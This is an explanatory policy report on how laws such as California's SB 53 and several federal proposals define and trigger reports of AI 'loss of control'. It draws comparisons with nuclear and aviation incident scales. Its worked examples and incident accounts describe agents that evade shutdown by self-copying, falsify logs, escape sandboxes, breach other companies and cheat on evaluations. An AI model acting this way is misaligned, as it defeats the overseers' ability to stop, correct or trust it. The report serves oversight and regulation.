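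This definition concerns people's ability to get what they want, which may or may not involve controlling a machine. A farmer who cannot cook, they write, will go hungry even after a great harvest. They think people need four things to be in control, and that AI can undermine each of them:

- People must be able to choose goals and revise them. An AI system can interfere with this by persuading someone to pursue an unrealistic goal.
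- They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. Long reliance on AI can weaken the skills they use to decide.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A court flooded with fake evidence generated by AI may not have it.
- The parts of an organisation must pursue compatible goals. Air Canada's chatbot did not when it offered discounts against company policy.

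None of this requires an AI system more intelligent than people. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it, as with the flood of fake evidence, which nobody controls. Chin and colleagues conclude that people already lose control to AI in varying degrees, and that the potential for such losses has long existed.

They also hold that anyone making a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. For example, Air Canada lost control of what its chatbot promised but not of the airline. This requirement is useful because a company or an official would have to specify what had been lost. The four schemes differ partly because they are based on different unstated assumptions about who has control and at what level.

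The definition would be far too wide as a legal test. If a shop's rival used AI to set lower prices, the shop might miss its sales target and so lose some control under this definition, even though every AI system involved had done what its owner wanted. Chin and colleagues wanted to explain how people lose control. A statute would also need a rule for deciding which losses matter.

### Loss of control as a threshold

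Some researchers think that people either control a sufficiently capable AI system or have lost control of it for good, and that losing control would put humanity's survival at risk. Bollinger and colleagues trace this view to the early literature on AI safety, including a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The main reason is that an AI system could resist. Unlike a faulty machine, a capable system that tried to avoid correction could learn from each attempt to correct it, copy itself and prepare for the next one. Once it could defeat the best attempt people could make, later attempts would probably fail too. Even many incidents of agents deleting databases would not amount to this kind of loss of control, because in each case people could still repair the damage and the agent could not stop them.

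*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason for studying systems that seek power. It argues that a system that actively resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. The paper's definition of loss of control is broader and covers any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

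There is some weak evidence that AI systems could become able to resist in this way. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate autonomously. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The systems tested were available by mid-2025, so the review cannot show how close newer ones are to a threshold. A realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties might be too risky for responsible researchers to run.

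The two views can be combined, because control can decline gradually and still reach a threshold where it is lost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares people to the owner of a tiger cub. The cub grows gradually, but there may still be a day when its owner can no longer hold it. "Strict" loss of control and "impossible" recovery are also thresholds, placed at the top of graded schemes. Researchers still disagree about whether the small failures of control in the lower grades are early stages of a large one or a different kind of problem.

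### Does a broad definition weaken the term?

Stix and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The worry about "crying wolf" is that if officials hear "loss of control" used both for this and for an AI system that has taken over a power grid, they may assume that the second report is also exaggerated. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses a narrow definition partly because catastrophic incidents need different treatment and greater urgency.

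Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worry about the same scepticism but respond in the opposite way. They ran two crisis simulations and concluded that many policymakers had little idea what loss of control would involve. They think documented cases, including fairly small ones, can persuade people that the subject is not science fiction. Both positions rest on predictions about how officials react to warnings, and each could be right about some officials.

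Graded names solve part of the problem by calling an unwanted purchase a "deviation" and reserving "loss of control" for more serious cases. But Apollo's grading leaves out information that a regulator would want. An agent that misunderstands a shopping request and one that forges records to avoid shutdown both count as deviations if the damage is small. The second is much more worrying, and the warning scale distinguishes the two, although it is ambiguous.

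### One event on every scheme

Suppose a distributor of medical supplies uses an agent, built on another company's model, to plan its deliveries. On Friday evening a manager tells the agent to stop. The agent starts a second copy of itself on the distributor's cloud account, writes a false log entry showing that it has stopped, and keeps changing routes all weekend. Staff find out on Monday, after clinics complain, and the cloud provider closes the account on Tuesday. Nobody is hurt, but late deliveries and repairs cost $40 million.

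| Scheme | Where the event falls | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and persistence | Deviation | $40 million is far below $1.4 billion |
| Warning levels | Consistent with Level 2, 3 or 4 | It is one incident, but it shows several indicators, concealment and harm |
| Difficulty of recovery | Outside the definition, or Class 0 | Closing one account was enough |
| Setting and getting goals | A temporary loss for the distributor | It could not run its deliveries as it wanted for four days |
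| Developer's ability to predict and steer | Possibly a loss | Whether the failure was a rare exception or showed that the model was unreliable |
| Threshold | Not a loss | People stopped the agent |

Changing the story shows what each scheme measures. If the distributor were large enough for the same behaviour to cost $2 billion, the event would become a bounded loss of control, though the agent would be no harder to stop. If the agent had carried on only because a software fault had blocked the manager's message, and it had neither copied itself nor written a false log, the event would still be a deviation, but there would be no signs of self-preservation or deception to count on the warning scale.

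### What could an official check within days?

If the distributor called a state official on Wednesday, the official could probably confirm that the event had cost less than $1.4 billion, because $40 million is far below that threshold. An event near the threshold would be much harder to classify, since repair bills and insurance claims can take months to arrive. The answer could also change, because Stix and colleagues accept that a scenario may cascade from one degree to the next. No official could confirm within days that a disaster had permanently destroyed humanity's potential, and no one would be alive to confirm an extinction.

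When the evidence is an incident, the easiest boundary to check on the warning scale is between Levels 1 and 2, because the official only needs to ask the company whether it happened in a test or in live use. The indicators take more judgment. An official could establish that the log entry was false, but would need a view about why the agent wrote it to call it scheming. Uuk and colleagues found that even published experiments on strategic deception left doubt about whether models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns under artificial conditions.

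Levels 3 and 4 also depend on what is happening at other companies. Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most revealing records, such as developers' internal logs, are private. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected copying between servers as low for outsiders but high for someone with a regulator's access. An official who can demand records could therefore check much more than a researcher, though collecting them from dozens of companies would probably take longer than a few days.

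*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* excludes detection and verification from its scope, but one of its examples shows how hard it would be to verify a recovery. A hostile system could hide pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the system once governments relax their emergency measures. After two quiet days, an official could not tell whether the system was gone or dormant. It is even harder to verify that recovery is impossible, because that is a prediction about everything people might try later.

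The response classes are much easier to check. Officials would know within hours whether responders had disrupted one data centre or cut off a national network. But the class depends on what people decided to do, so a panicked government could turn a minor event into a Class 1 incident, and a hesitant one could make a serious event look minor.

To apply the definition based on goals, the official could ask the distributor what it had wanted and compare that with the delivery records. This works for one company over one weekend, but it would not work for a society that had slowly handed its decisions to AI, because there would be no incident to investigate. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to identify the moment when they lost it. Uuk and colleagues add that after the most severe losses of control, people may not be able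 to detect the incident at all, or trace it to a particular system. Officials could therefore be least able to confirm the most serious events in time.

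## Can a bright-line rule mark a point on a gradual scale?

Laws often draw sharp lines across gradual quantities. Citizens gain the vote on a set birthday, although judgment matures gradually, and in most American states it is an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent. So the fact that control over AI comes in degrees does not by itself stop a legislature from drawing a line. But control, unlike age, speed or blood alcohol, has no unit and no method of measurement. Aviation and nuclear power face a similar problem. Their rules mostly require reports of observable events, and the seriousness of each event is judged afterwards.

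### Why accept a line that is sometimes wrong?

A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but it is over-inclusive, because it prohibits careful driving at 70 on an empty road at noon, and under-inclusive, because it allows driving at 60 in thick fog. SB 53's loss-of-control trigger has both faults. It probably covers a robot that stops responding for three seconds and breaks a worker's finger, but not an agent that escapes for a week and hurts nobody.

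The best-known example in legal theory is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart treated an ordinary car as a clear case of a vehicle. As Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Lon Fuller replied by imagining patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it would not disturb people using the park.

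Legislatures accept such errors because bright lines are easy to apply. A driver can tell from her speedometer whether she is speeding, without legal advice, and a police officer who dislikes her has little room to treat her differently from other drivers. Sometimes it hardly matters where the line falls, as long as there is one. A country can choose either side of the road to drive on, for example, but everyone has to know which it is.

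A bright-line rule can also work alongside a standard. American prosecutors can usually charge a visibly impaired driver whose blood alcohol was 0.06 per cent, which is below the usual legal limit. The limit covers the common case, and the impairment standard covers some of the drivers below it.

A bright-line rule can still turn a small difference in conduct into a large difference in legal result. Kolber, a law professor, calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in what someone does gradually changes the legal result. In a "bumpy" law, a small change can make an enormous difference or none. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, accepts that the law must draw lines but argues that "the lines need not have such dramatic effects". How much this matters depends on the duty. Putting the boundary between manslaughter and murder in the wrong place can add decades to someone's prison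 sentence, while setting a reporting trigger slightly too low gives a company some extra paperwork.

### Why no wording settles every case

Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), why even careful rules leave some cases unsettled. General words have plain cases, where everybody agrees, and a fringe where there are reasons both for and against applying the word. Hart called this open texture. A car is plainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote a rule about vehicles may never have thought about a child's electric toy car.

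Hart traced the problem to two human limits. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but has not yet chosen between quiet and a child's fun. Similarly, the Californian legislators who required reports of a loss of control that injures someone had not decided whether "loss of control" covers one runaway agent out of thousands running on the same model. They probably had not considered the question.

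A legislature could try to prevent this by fixing a rigid definition in advance. Hart warned that doing so means "blindly prejudging" cases nobody has seen, and that the definition will eventually include things the rule's purpose does not. He also criticised the idea that a word must have the same meaning in every rule. In the 1951 English case Garner v Burr, the law required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres, and Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle, because the law aimed partly to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) points out that the coop might not count as a vehicle under a tax on vehicles.

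By the same reasoning, "loss of control" could have a wide meaning in a rule on risk assessment and a narrow one in a reporting duty. Having two meanings would cause confusion, but a drafter could avoid this by using a different phrase for the reporting duty.

Hart also described how lawmakers can handle cases that vary too much to list. A legislature can set a broad aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and have a specialist body write detailed rules for each industry. Or it can leave people to judge what is reasonable and let courts correct them later, as in negligence law. California has not really done either for loss of control, since no agency has express power to define the phrase and few disputes about it are likely to reach a court.

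Hart thought fixed rules work best where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs everything else. The law can simply prohibit killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because little else about a killing changes how people see it. Some AI events may have this quality. A regulator would probably want to know about almost any case in which a model copied its own weights to a server outside the company. By contrast, an agent that exceeds its instructions could have done anything from buying the wrong brand of printer paper to attacking a hospital.

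### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between the two in economic terms. The legislature works out what a rule requires before people act, whereas somebody works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to predict or apply it. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, a rule is more efficient because the work is done once. If it comes up rarely and differs each time, a standard avoids working out answers that nobody will use.

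Loss of control falls between these cases. California's attorney general claims that OpenAI has admitted at least 80 losses of control in testing, which suggests that some kinds of event are common enough for a rule, but the rare, strange events most need a standard. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can list thirty specific events, so a rule that replaces a vague phrase need not be crude.

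Any list will soon be outdated, because AI systems change faster than statutes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends having a way to change what a threshold measures over time, as well as its number. SB 53's yearly review does not cover the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

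### Montana's experiment with "reasonable" speed

In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, though most other states used a number. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) instead set a standard, requiring people to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper", considering the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road surface and the view ahead.

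In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court heard the case of a driver named Stanko, who had driven a fairly new car in excellent condition at 85 miles an hour on a dry rural road, in clear daylight with no significant traffic. The court found that the law did not clearly prohibit this and struck down the provision that made it a criminal offence to drive faster than was reasonable and proper. It called the provision "void for vagueness on its face", a phrase it repeated in a companion case, *State v. Stanko*. The vote was 4 to 3, and the attorney general said he would ask for a limit of 75 miles an hour on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). The legislature adopted that limit, support for which had already grown after 265 people died on Montana's roads in 1997, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. One bad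 year does not prove that the standard caused the deaths.

The ruling rests on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law prohibits. Varat's *Vagueness* quotes the classic American test, from 1926, under which a law is too vague if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Vague laws can punish people who had no warning, and they give police, prosecutors and judges wide discretion.

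A company would probably not get SB 53's loss-of-control trigger struck down for vagueness. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that business regulation faces a less strict vagueness test than other laws, and that courts should tolerate more vagueness where the penalties are civil, as they are in SB 53. According to McCarl's article in the *Hastings Constitutional Law Quarterly*, courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation. The trigger also requires a death or injury, which helps companies tell when it might apply. Three of Montana's seven judges would have upheld even the speed law, and most states keep a "reasonable speed" duty alongside their numerical limits.

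Fair notice still matters in practice, because vague wording leads careful companies to pay legal fees and file unneeded reports. It would matter much more if the legislature removed SB 53's injury condition and left "loss of control" undefined.

### The heap of ignored commands

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is a philosophical puzzle about gradual scales. Suppose an agent receives a million stop commands and ignores one. Few people would call that a loss of control. If ignoring one is not a loss of control, ignoring two seems not to be one either, since one more failure can hardly make the difference. But repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that people still control an agent that ignores every command.

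A legislature can avoid the paradox by choosing a number, such as one ignored command in a thousand. The number would be arbitrary, as the voting age is, but a company could apply it. If the law keeps the vague word, someone else has to decide where the line falls, and under SB 53 the developer decides first. A state could not solve this by telling companies to report clear losses of control and ignore doubtful ones, because companies would disagree about which cases were doubtful. Endicott, in *Vagueness and Legal Theory*, calls this blurred edge around the doubtful cases "higher-order" vagueness. He argues that theories on which vague laws leave judges no discretion cannot account for it.

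Vagueness is easy to confuse with generality. "Any animal" is very general but not very vague, since it covers both mice and elephants and leaves few doubtful cases. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, discusses the philosopher Roy Sorensen's claim that most arguments for vague laws are really arguments for general ones. Lanius accepts much of this but rejects the further claim that vagueness has no use in law. Sorensen's distinction helps drafters whoever is right. Lawmakers often defend loose wording by saying that nobody can predict what AI will do next, but a general phrase such as "any unauthorised connection to an outside network" would also cover future systems, and a company could tell fairly easily whether such a connection had occurred.

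### What makes control harder to measure than speed

Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height, and someone who has to mark where "tall" begins without knowing whether the tall women are needed to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. He thinks the law often puts jurors in this position. In many American states, a reckless killing is murder rather than manslaughter if the recklessness showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Recklessness has no units, and judges do not usually tell jurors what sentence follows from each verdict, so jurors have little basis for choosing a point on the scale. A developer deciding whether deception has "materially" increased catastrophic risk under SB 53 has much the same problem. Kolber would tell people what follows from the line they are drawing. A company could apply the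 word "materially" better if the act explained what officials would do with its report.

Control also has several dimensions, and strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. Suppose one agent stops within a second of any command but ignores half its other instructions. A second follows instructions almost perfectly but takes a day to shut down, because it runs on hundreds of servers. To rank them on one scale, somebody would have to decide how many disobeyed instructions are as bad as an hour's delay. Measurement can't settle that, because it is a judgment about which dangers matter most.

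Police can measure a driver's speed themselves, but an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its system. Hart compared law to a game in which the players keep their own score, which works fairly well until a disputed point matters enough for them to want an official scorer. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services partly fills that role, but it relies on developers' own reports, apart from occasional reports from the public.

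The system may also hide the facts. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and regulators took years to find out. An AI agent can deceive without anyone programming it to. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach worked out for themselves how to falsify their activity records. A legal line based on those records would have been precise but given the wrong result. It would be much more reliable if based on records the agent could not edit, such as a cloud provider's bill or a log kept on separate equipment.

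An injury trigger avoids many of these difficulties, but some injuries are still borderline. Kolber notes that New York's assault law counts "substantial pain" as a physical injury, and pain comes in degrees. The greater weakness is that an injury trigger misses many events.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose AI agents take 200 unauthorised actions a year at the companies a law covers, and none of them injures anyone. Ten are serious precursors, meaning that they caused little harm but show that a much worse event has become more likely. The other 190 are of no interest to the state. One version of the law requires a report only if someone is injured. Another requires a report whenever an agent crosses a security boundary, such as the edge of its sandbox, which covers nine of the ten precursors and 60 of the unimportant events. Each report costs $20,000, including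 the company's time and the state's.

| | Injury trigger | Boundary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious precursors reported, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Unneeded reports, out of 190 other events | 0 | 60 |
| Total cost at $20,000 a report | $0 | $1.38 million |
| Cost for each precursor caught | None caught | About $153,000 |

The boundary trigger is worth having if catching a precursor is worth more than about $153,000 on average. If a precursor could lead to a disaster costing $1 billion, the lowest figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, catching it would have to prevent the disaster only about once in 6,500 times to justify the cost. On these numbers the wider trigger seems well worth its cost, even though 87 per cent of the reports it produces are unneeded.

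Now suppose that agents hide most of the serious crossings, so the trigger catches three precursors instead of nine but still produces 60 unneeded reports. The total cost falls slightly, to $1.26 million, but the cost per precursor caught nearly triples, to $420,000. The trigger could still be worthwhile, since it would break even if about one in 2,400 precursors caught led to preventing the $1 billion disaster. But working on tamper-proof records might do more good than rewording the trigger.

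The calculation assumes that officials notice the important reports among the rest. If they had time to read only 23 of the original 69, picked at random, they would on average read three of the nine that mattered. A scale of severity would help them decide which to read first.

### The nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 0, for events of no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

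Raters score an event separately on its effects on people and the environment, its effects on radiation barriers inside the plant, and how far it weakened the plant's defence in depth, meaning the layers of protection between a fault and a disaster. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level, so raters don't have to weigh one kind of effect against another, such as a damaged barrier against a radiation dose.

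Counting lost layers of protection also means that an event can receive a fairly high rating without harming anyone. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation but disabled several safety systems, and was rated Level 3. A similar method would rate the Hugging Face breach as much more serious than a rating based on financial cost would, because several of OpenAI's safeguards failed or were not switched on. Nuclear engineers know which layers a plant should have, but AI developers do not yet agree on an equivalent list, so the method may not transfer neatly.

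The scale is meant to help officials explain events to the public, and it does not replace national reporting laws. The IAEA's manual warns against using it to decide on emergency measures or to choose which events to study, since people can learn important lessons from minor events. The IAEA also draws a line within the scale by asking countries to notify it of events at Level 2 or above.

The Fukushima disaster showed how badly a scale can work while an event is still going on. Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident Level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7 only on 12 April, although the reactor cores had melted within the first few days. The regulator lacked reliable measurements from inside the plant, and the low provisional rating probably sounded reassuring. Level 7 is the highest level, so Fukushima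 received the same rating as Chernobyl, even though the regulator estimated that Chernobyl had released about ten times as much radioactive material.

On the evening of 12 March, when the official level was still 4, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, without waiting for a final rating. A law that required AI companies to act only when an incident reached a certain level would lose this protection against delay, because the company would have to settle the level first.

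### Aviation

Aviation often uses the term "loss of control", but pilots do not have to decide whether a loss of control has occurred before they have a duty to report. Stix and colleagues found official sources that use the term for an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight path. Safety bodies use "loss of control in flight" as a standard accident category. Investigators usually assign it after examining the wreckage and flight recorders, which may take a year or more.

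The duty to report depends on simpler facts. Under international aviation rules, an event is an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, seriously damages the aircraft, or leaves it missing. A serious incident is one in which there was a high probability of an accident. That definition is a standard, and the rules list examples to make it easier to apply. In the United States, operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain other events, whether or not anybody was hurt. Those events include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight control system, and the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. The threshold of more than half is arbitrary, but a pilot can check it by counting the displays.

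When aviation sets numerical limits for control, it can state them in physical units. Training guidance for airliners generally treats an aircraft as "upset" if it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or banks more than 45 degrees. There are no equivalent units for an AI agent, which, unlike a flight recorder, might also have a reason to give false information.

In aviation, a voluntary scheme covers much of what falls below the line. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. An AI company may be less willing to use such a scheme, since a leaked report could affect a share sale or a lawsuit. There are also far fewer frontier developers than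 airlines and pilots, so removing names from a report would do little to hide its source.

Aviation's lists came from decades of crashes, so they cover the kinds of failure that investigators have already seen. A list of AI events would draw on much less experience and would miss more. It would need a general clause, like the international definition of a serious incident, for events that nobody had thought to include. Companies would disagree about borderline cases under that clause, but only for events that the list had missed.

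### Which duties suit a line, and which suit a scale?

A bright-line rule suits a duty to report within days, because the company has incomplete facts and a reason to read vague words in its own favour, and a mistaken report does little harm. The rule should depend on a specific event, such as a crossed boundary or an ignored stop command. Asking the company to judge how much control it had lost would bring back all the difficulties of measuring control.

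A scale is more useful once officials know about an event, because they can use it to decide how closely to investigate and can correct a wrong rating later. It can also reduce the cost of reporting. In the invented example, suppose companies send a two-page notice costing $2,000 for each of the 69 crossings, and officials then request full reports, at $20,000 each, on the 20 that look most serious. The total would be $538,000. If those 20 included all nine precursors, each one caught would cost about $60,000, well under half the original figure. The saving disappears if officials choose badly, and letting companies choose would be risky.

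A scale also suits risk assessment before a release, because the developer has time to gather evidence and must judge how likely and how bad a harm might be. A line is useful here only as a minimum, such as a set of dangers that every developer must study. A pass mark would be easier to abuse, since a company could train a model until it just passed the test without making it much safer.

Duties about product design mostly need a standard that gets stricter as the danger increases, as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A hospital and a shop need different amounts of oversight, and no single number would suit both. The article's requirement that two people check a facial recognition match is a reasonable exception, because the danger of a false match outweighs most other circumstances.

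SB 53 scales penalties to the severity of the violation, up to a maximum, so a company that misjudged a close case could pay much less than one that concealed an obvious incident.

Shutdown orders are the hardest to fit to a bright-line rule, because a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. If the line is too low, officials could cut off a service that hospitals depend on because of a minor fault. If it is too high, they could have no power to act until the system was beyond stopping. California's proposed ground, a serious risk of loss of human control, is a standard rather than a bright line, and it gives officials wide discretion to interpret a phrase that the state has never defined. Officials could reduce the harm from a mistake by first cutting an agent's internet access, then pausing the affected use, and shutting down the whole model only if that failed. A system that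 was copying itself to other servers might not leave time for the early steps, so officials would also need the power to skip them, with a court reviewing the order within days.

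## Which other reporting triggers have been proposed?

Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to replace or supplement SB 53's harm threshold, but none was binding at the start of December 2026. Some proposals would base the duty to report on what an AI system did, whether or not it hurt anyone. Others would base it on whether the system crossed a security boundary, or on how much officials would learn from the event. Most proposals that would let officials halt a model keep a much higher threshold.

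A good trigger would catch events like the Hugging Face breach without sending officials more reports than they can read. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, thinks the true figure is probably over 80. At those rates, an office would receive 90 to 240 reports a year, or about two to five a week, which one or two people could read. The number would probably rise once companies had a legal duty to report, because they would look harder for cases.

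### Triggers based on conduct

The broadest wording comes from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. In U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of these things:

- behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming"
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
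- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals that differ from the intended ones
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm, and none sets a minimum level of seriousness, so the customer-service bot that answers in French against its operator's instructions would meet the definition. A court could read the word "otherwise" to mean that the first six items must also involve harm to humanity, but then almost no real event would qualify. The definition also covers any AI system, however simple, although the bill imposes duties only on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

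As a reporting trigger, this definition would have covered every 2026 incident described so far, along with an enormous number of trivial ones. To use invented figures, if a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and broke an instruction in one of every 10,000, that company alone would have 1,000 reportable events a day. Testing would add more, since METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena.

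Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the definition for testing rather than as a reporting trigger. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced models and estimate how likely each is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which covers loss-of-control scenarios, deceiving designers or operators, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts at any of these. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. A wide definition does little harm here, because it mostly gives testers more behaviour to look for.

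The bill does not require reports of individual incidents. If it had been law in July, OpenAI would not have had to tell the department about the Hugging Face breach, although officials could have demanded information once they heard of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, found only "a handful of small issues" with the bill in its favourable assessment, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). As of June 2026, the latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* was the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025.

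In October 2026 three federal agencies adopted a narrower conduct test as part of ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which deals with cybersecurity. They call the events covered by the test "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

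According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so an operator need not have foreseen and prohibited the exact action. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

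The word "significant" excludes the bot that answers in French, though companies would still disagree about borderline cases. "Uninstructed" also excludes hijacked agents. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. Separating hijacked agents from those that depart from their task on their own helps engineers study the cause, but it matters much less to the company whose files the agent has deleted. It is also unclear whether the definition covers Anthropic's breaches of three companies. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, so Anthropic could argue that they were attacking as instructed.

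According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies do not have to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA because the practices are voluntary, but they must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting some cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

### Triggers based on a security boundary

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential ...", as Engadget quotes the request. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development, with particular attention to models that try to get around internal controls, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

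This would be a duty to watch for dangerous conduct, not to report it. If California had used the same words as a reporting trigger, the trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke into another company's servers and downloaded private code. The trigger would lead to very few unneeded reports, because breaking through security and obtaining confidential information is seldom trivial.

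The wording would miss a good deal, however. It requires both conditions, so an agent that broke into a hospital's network and switched off a server without reading anything might not qualify. It also protects only third parties. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own package service before they attacked Hugging Face, and the trigger would not have applied until they reached a third party. The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government site would not count either, because the form was open to the public.

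OpenAI's request had not changed the law by December. It is unclear how far the request reversed the company's earlier position. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) lists OpenAI among the companies that lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI notes that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking for state rules to match federal and international ones, but did not name the bill.

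### SB 53's list without the injuries

A simpler approach keeps California's four kinds of incident but removes the harm condition from some of them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, removes it for two. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any "loss of control of such model", within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that either had happened. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

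The change to the weights trigger is a clear improvement. In the earlier example, where a criminal group copies a model in March and uses it to poison someone in September, the developer would have to report the theft in March. The trigger would also cover some minor cases, such as an employee opening a file she has no permission to see, but a developer could describe those in a few lines.

The loss-of-control trigger is harder to assess because the bill, like SB 53, does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary whose writer is not a lawyer, takes it to cover "any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox". On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report as soon as it realised that agents had reached the internet. But the trigger refers to control of the model, and OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could shut down every copy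 at any time. This argument seldom mattered under SB 53 because of the injury condition, but it could decide most cases under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill's penalties give developers a strong reason not to rely on the argument. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that waited thirty days on a reading that a court later rejected could owe up to $30 million. A cautious company would report every escape from a sandbox and perhaps every ignored stop command. An official definition would reduce the guesswork. The bill's rulemaking section lets the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security raise the size thresholds for developers and require extra information in reports, but does not mention defining loss of control.

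### Triggers based on what officials would learn

Arnold and Llerena think current laws depend too heavily on concepts that are hard to prove. Under SB 53's deception trigger, for example, a company must show that an agent deceived it and that catastrophic risk materially increased, even though reports are meant to help officials work such things out. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even without harm. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

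They think reporting should depend on "what information is most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest covering information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach fits all three descriptions. The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May and June probably fit the last, since they showed that agents were getting round the limits on their internet access. No other proposal covers those warnings as clearly.

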